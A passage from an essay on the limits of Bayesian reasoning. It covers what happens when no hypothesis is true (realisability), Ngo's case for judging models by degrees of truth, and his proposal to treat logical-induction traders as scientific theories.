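Wyeth asked whether this made Ngo's view only a claim about structure, namely that a coalition is just a robust way for an agent to act approximately as if it had one set of beliefs and one set of goals. Wyeth would have found that quite plausible, but Ngo didn't accept it. He suspects that robustness does mean this in the limit. However, he thinks nobody yet knows what it means to act "approximately" like such an agent in realistic conditions, because agents with beliefs and goals, as theorists now describe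 them, can't learn new concepts.

Whether that is true depends on what counts as learning a concept. Veness and colleagues describe their Pac-Man player as having learned several important concepts, including not to run into walls. But every tree it could use was part of the average from the start, and practice changed only the weights and the counts. AIXI is the extreme case because it starts with every computable environment, which already includes any concept a program can express. Ngo thinks this is so unlike anything a realistic agent could do that it is a different process from thinking, rather than an idealised form of it, and happens to reach the same result in the infinite limit. An agent with limited memory has to start with a shorter list of hypotheses, which may not include the true one.

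### When every hypothesis is false

Bayesian learning works very well when realisability holds, meaning that the learner's hypotheses include the truth. Veness and colleagues prove that, for a mixture like the one in MC-AIXI-CTW, the total expected squared error of the agent's predictions over all time is at most ln(1/w), where w is the true environment's initial weight. If w is one in a thousand, the total is less than 7. If no hypothesis is exactly true, the bound has an extra term for how badly the best one fits, and this term can grow without limit.

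Suppose a walker lives in a town where it rains on half of all days, at random. She considers only two hypotheses, that it rains on 80 per cent of days or on 20 per cent. She starts with even odds. Each wet day multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each dry day divides them by 4. If 55 of the first hundred days are wet, the odds are 4^10, or about a million to one, in favour of the first hypothesis. If 45 are wet, she is equally sure of the second. A split at least this uneven occurs in more than a third of hundred-day runs.

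She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but she is almost certain of something false. After 45 wet days she also makes bad decisions. With the utilities from the umbrella example, she expects 8 from leaving her umbrella at home and 6 from taking it, so she leaves it, but her walks without it are worth only 5 on average. If she had given the true hypothesis even a 1 per cent chance at the start, it would now be nearly 100,000 times as probable as its nearest rival.

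She could also have ignored the weather and kept giving the two false hypotheses equal weight. Their average is a 50 per cent chance of rain, which is exactly right. This method works here only by luck, since it would do badly in a town where it rained on 80 per cent of days. But the example shows that when realisability fails, Bayes' rule can lead to worse predictions than a much cruder way of combining the same hypotheses.

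It also becomes unclear what her probabilities mean. A commenter on Ngo's essay mentioned a proposal to read a hypothesis's probability as the chance that it is the closest to the truth of those under consideration. This reading doesn't fit the walker's numbers. Someone with no initial idea of the town's climate who saw 55 wet days in a hundred should be only about 84 per cent sure that the true frequency is closer to 80 per cent than to 20. Ngo objected that, under the proposal, the second-best hypothesis could get an arbitrarily low probability, however close it came to the best. The commenter saw no clear reason to maximise expected utility with such probabilities.

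Realisability was the main reason Wyeth changed his mind about Bayesianism. He had become less confident that agents embedded in our universe can ever satisfy it. He credited conversations with Ngo and Demski, the work of Vanessa Kosoy and others, and a point he learned from the mathematician Vladimir Vovk, that it seems impossible to construct a universal mixture like AIXI's when running time is limited. A predictor that averages over every program that finishes within a second will itself need more than a second, so it isn't one of the programs it averages over. An opponent with slightly more computing time could run a copy of the predictor and always do whatever it gave a lower probability. AIXI avoids this problem only because it has unlimited computing power and its environments don't.

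Wyeth now regards Bayesian learning without realisability (the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses) as one way to combine the advice of experts, though an unusually principled one. Other methods allow experts that give advice on only some questions. The law of conservation of energy is such an expert, since it is useless for finding the half-life of tritium but very reliable where it applies. Wyeth considers logical induction an extreme case of these methods. He still endorses the Bayesian approach where one can write down a reasonable set of hypotheses that includes the truth.

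None of this persuaded him of coalitional agency, and it needn't have, because the walker's difficulty comes from her list of hypotheses. She would have it even without subagents, and knowing whether her terminal units are maximisers or heuristics wouldn't help her. The failure of realisability weakens the claim that agents ought to be Bayesian, but for reasons that have almost nothing to do with where the decomposition ends.

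### Models instead of propositions

Ngo had already rejected the assumption of realisability in his essay on why he is not a Bayesian, though he approached it through language. He argues that many statements are neither simply true nor simply false. The statement that a shop is 500 metres away is probably true as an approximation and false to the millimetre. In an example he takes from the writer David Chapman, someone says that there is water in the refrigerator, and the water turns out to be in the cells of an aubergine.

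Assigning degrees of truth to single statements causes trouble, however. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it is exactly true that all points on a sphere's surface are equally far from its centre. But it seems absurd to conclude that all points on the Earth's surface are equally far from its centre, because that would rule out mountains. Ngo therefore prefers to judge whole models. The statement about distances is exactly true within the spherical model. How well the model describes the Earth is a separate question and a matter of degree, since the model works well for many astronomical calculations but is useless for finding somewhere to ski.

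On this view, science mostly consists of building models, and Bayesianism offers very little guidance on how to do that. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, where one bit rules out half the possibilities. Ngo remarks that if every physicist with a doctorate had contributed even one bit towards a theory of quantum gravity, physicists would have found the theory long ago. They haven't, because the hard part is coming up with the right candidate. Ngo keeps Bayesianism as a special case, for situations simple enough that we already have all the relevant hypotheses and only one of them is exactly true. Wyeth reached a similar conclusion.

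Wentworth agreed with Ngo about the importance of large models but thought degrees of truth were the wrong approach. He argued that the error in "500 metres away" is a distance, so it should be measured in metres rather than in units of truth. An ambiguous sentence, in his view, has several possible meanings, and a Bayesian can assign probabilities to them. Ngo replied that sometimes there is no fact about which meaning is right. If a friend predicts that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years, he may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count.

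Wentworth answered that a Bayesian may stay uncertain about a quantity even after learning every physical fact, and gave the temperature of a gas as an example. In the standard model, the temperature determines how widely the particles' speeds vary, but someone who knew the speed of every particle could infer the temperature very precisely but not exactly. Similarly, the friend's meaning could be a variable in the listener's model that no amount of evidence would settle completely.

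Ngo returned to this in a later review of his own essay. He argued that vagueness, unlike uncertainty, doesn't obey the laws of probability. Someone who expresses the vagueness of "the Earth is a sphere" as a probability of 0.8 or 0.9 has to give the same probability to everything that follows from it, including the claim that there are no mountains. A Bayesian can avoid this by saying that "sphere" has a looser meaning in the original claim than in the inference about mountains. But this doesn't explain how one false model can be better than another. Physicists know that both Newton's mechanics and general relativity are false in some respects. A strict Bayesian gives each of them a probability of almost zero, and so needs another way to express that relativity is much closer to the truth.

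Demski defended degrees of truth for a different reason. "This sentence is false" can't be true or false without contradiction. If truth values run from 0 to 1 and the negation of a statement with value v has value 1 − v, the sentence must satisfy v = 1 − v, so its value is 1/2. Adding just one truth value, halfway between true and false, would also handle this sentence, but not "This sentence is either false or half true". A continuous range of values handles both, provided the language can't sharply separate complete truth from near-truth. One commenter accepted that self-reference might require something like this, but predicted that the result would look basically Bayesian for Ngo's purposes, and Demski agreed.

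Another commenter doubted that models are an alternative to propositions, because one can write any formal model as a list of propositions. Ngo accepted this for statements inside a model but still applied degrees of truth to the relation between the model and the world. He conceded some tension in his position, since a statement such as "the real temperature is close to the value in my model" is also a proposition.

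In his review, Ngo regretted opening the essay with degrees of truth, because this made them look like his main point. He also suggested that uncertainty arises within a fixed language, while vagueness arises when people can still vary the language they use to coordinate with each other. He thinks the same may be true of the subagents in one person. If so, a theory of how subagents agree on concepts would also be a theory of vagueness, but nobody has worked one out.

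### Scientific theories as traders

In 2026 Ngo proposed a more definite replacement for Bayesian reasoning, based on logical induction. He compared its traders to scientific theories and their wealth to degrees of truth. Unlike Bayesian hypotheses, traders don't have to cover everything that happens, can be right at the same time as other traders, and can join the market later. He admitted that his earlier essay was wrong to criticise logical induction for assigning probabilities to propositions, since logical induction also assigns something like degrees of truth to something like models.

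The comparison is incomplete in several ways. Traders profit only from results that come in after they place their bets, so a new theory gets no credit for explaining old evidence. A Bayesian who uses AIXI's prior gives full credit for old evidence. The prior guards against cheating by penalising complexity, since writing known results into a hypothesis makes it longer and lowers its starting probability. Scientists can't measure the complexity of their theories precisely, so they give some credit for old evidence and more for successful predictions. Ngo would like the market to do the same, but this might require traders to know which of their rivals had seen the results in advance.

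Wealth is also an awkward measure of truth. If a good theory is split into ten slightly different versions that share its money equally, each is about as true as the original but has a tenth of the wealth. A commenter added that the traders' budgets in the original construction are largely arbitrary, because the guarantee holds however the money is divided among them. The commenter thought the auctions of Oesterheld and colleagues fitted Ngo's purpose better, because hypotheses in those auctions lose their influence when they run out of money.

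Ngo's proposal also reopens the question of whether the units are maximisers or heuristics. A trader can be a crude rule that exploits inconsistent prices without any view of what is true, and he compares such traders to the reflexes behind many human actions. He expects most of the wealth to go eventually to traders that contain models with important insights and bet on them. He would like a proof that almost all the winners will use a particular kind of strategy, such as Kelly betting. This would show that a market can start with heuristics and end up controlled by units that behave like maximisers, at least when they bet. So far Ngo has only said that this seems likely.
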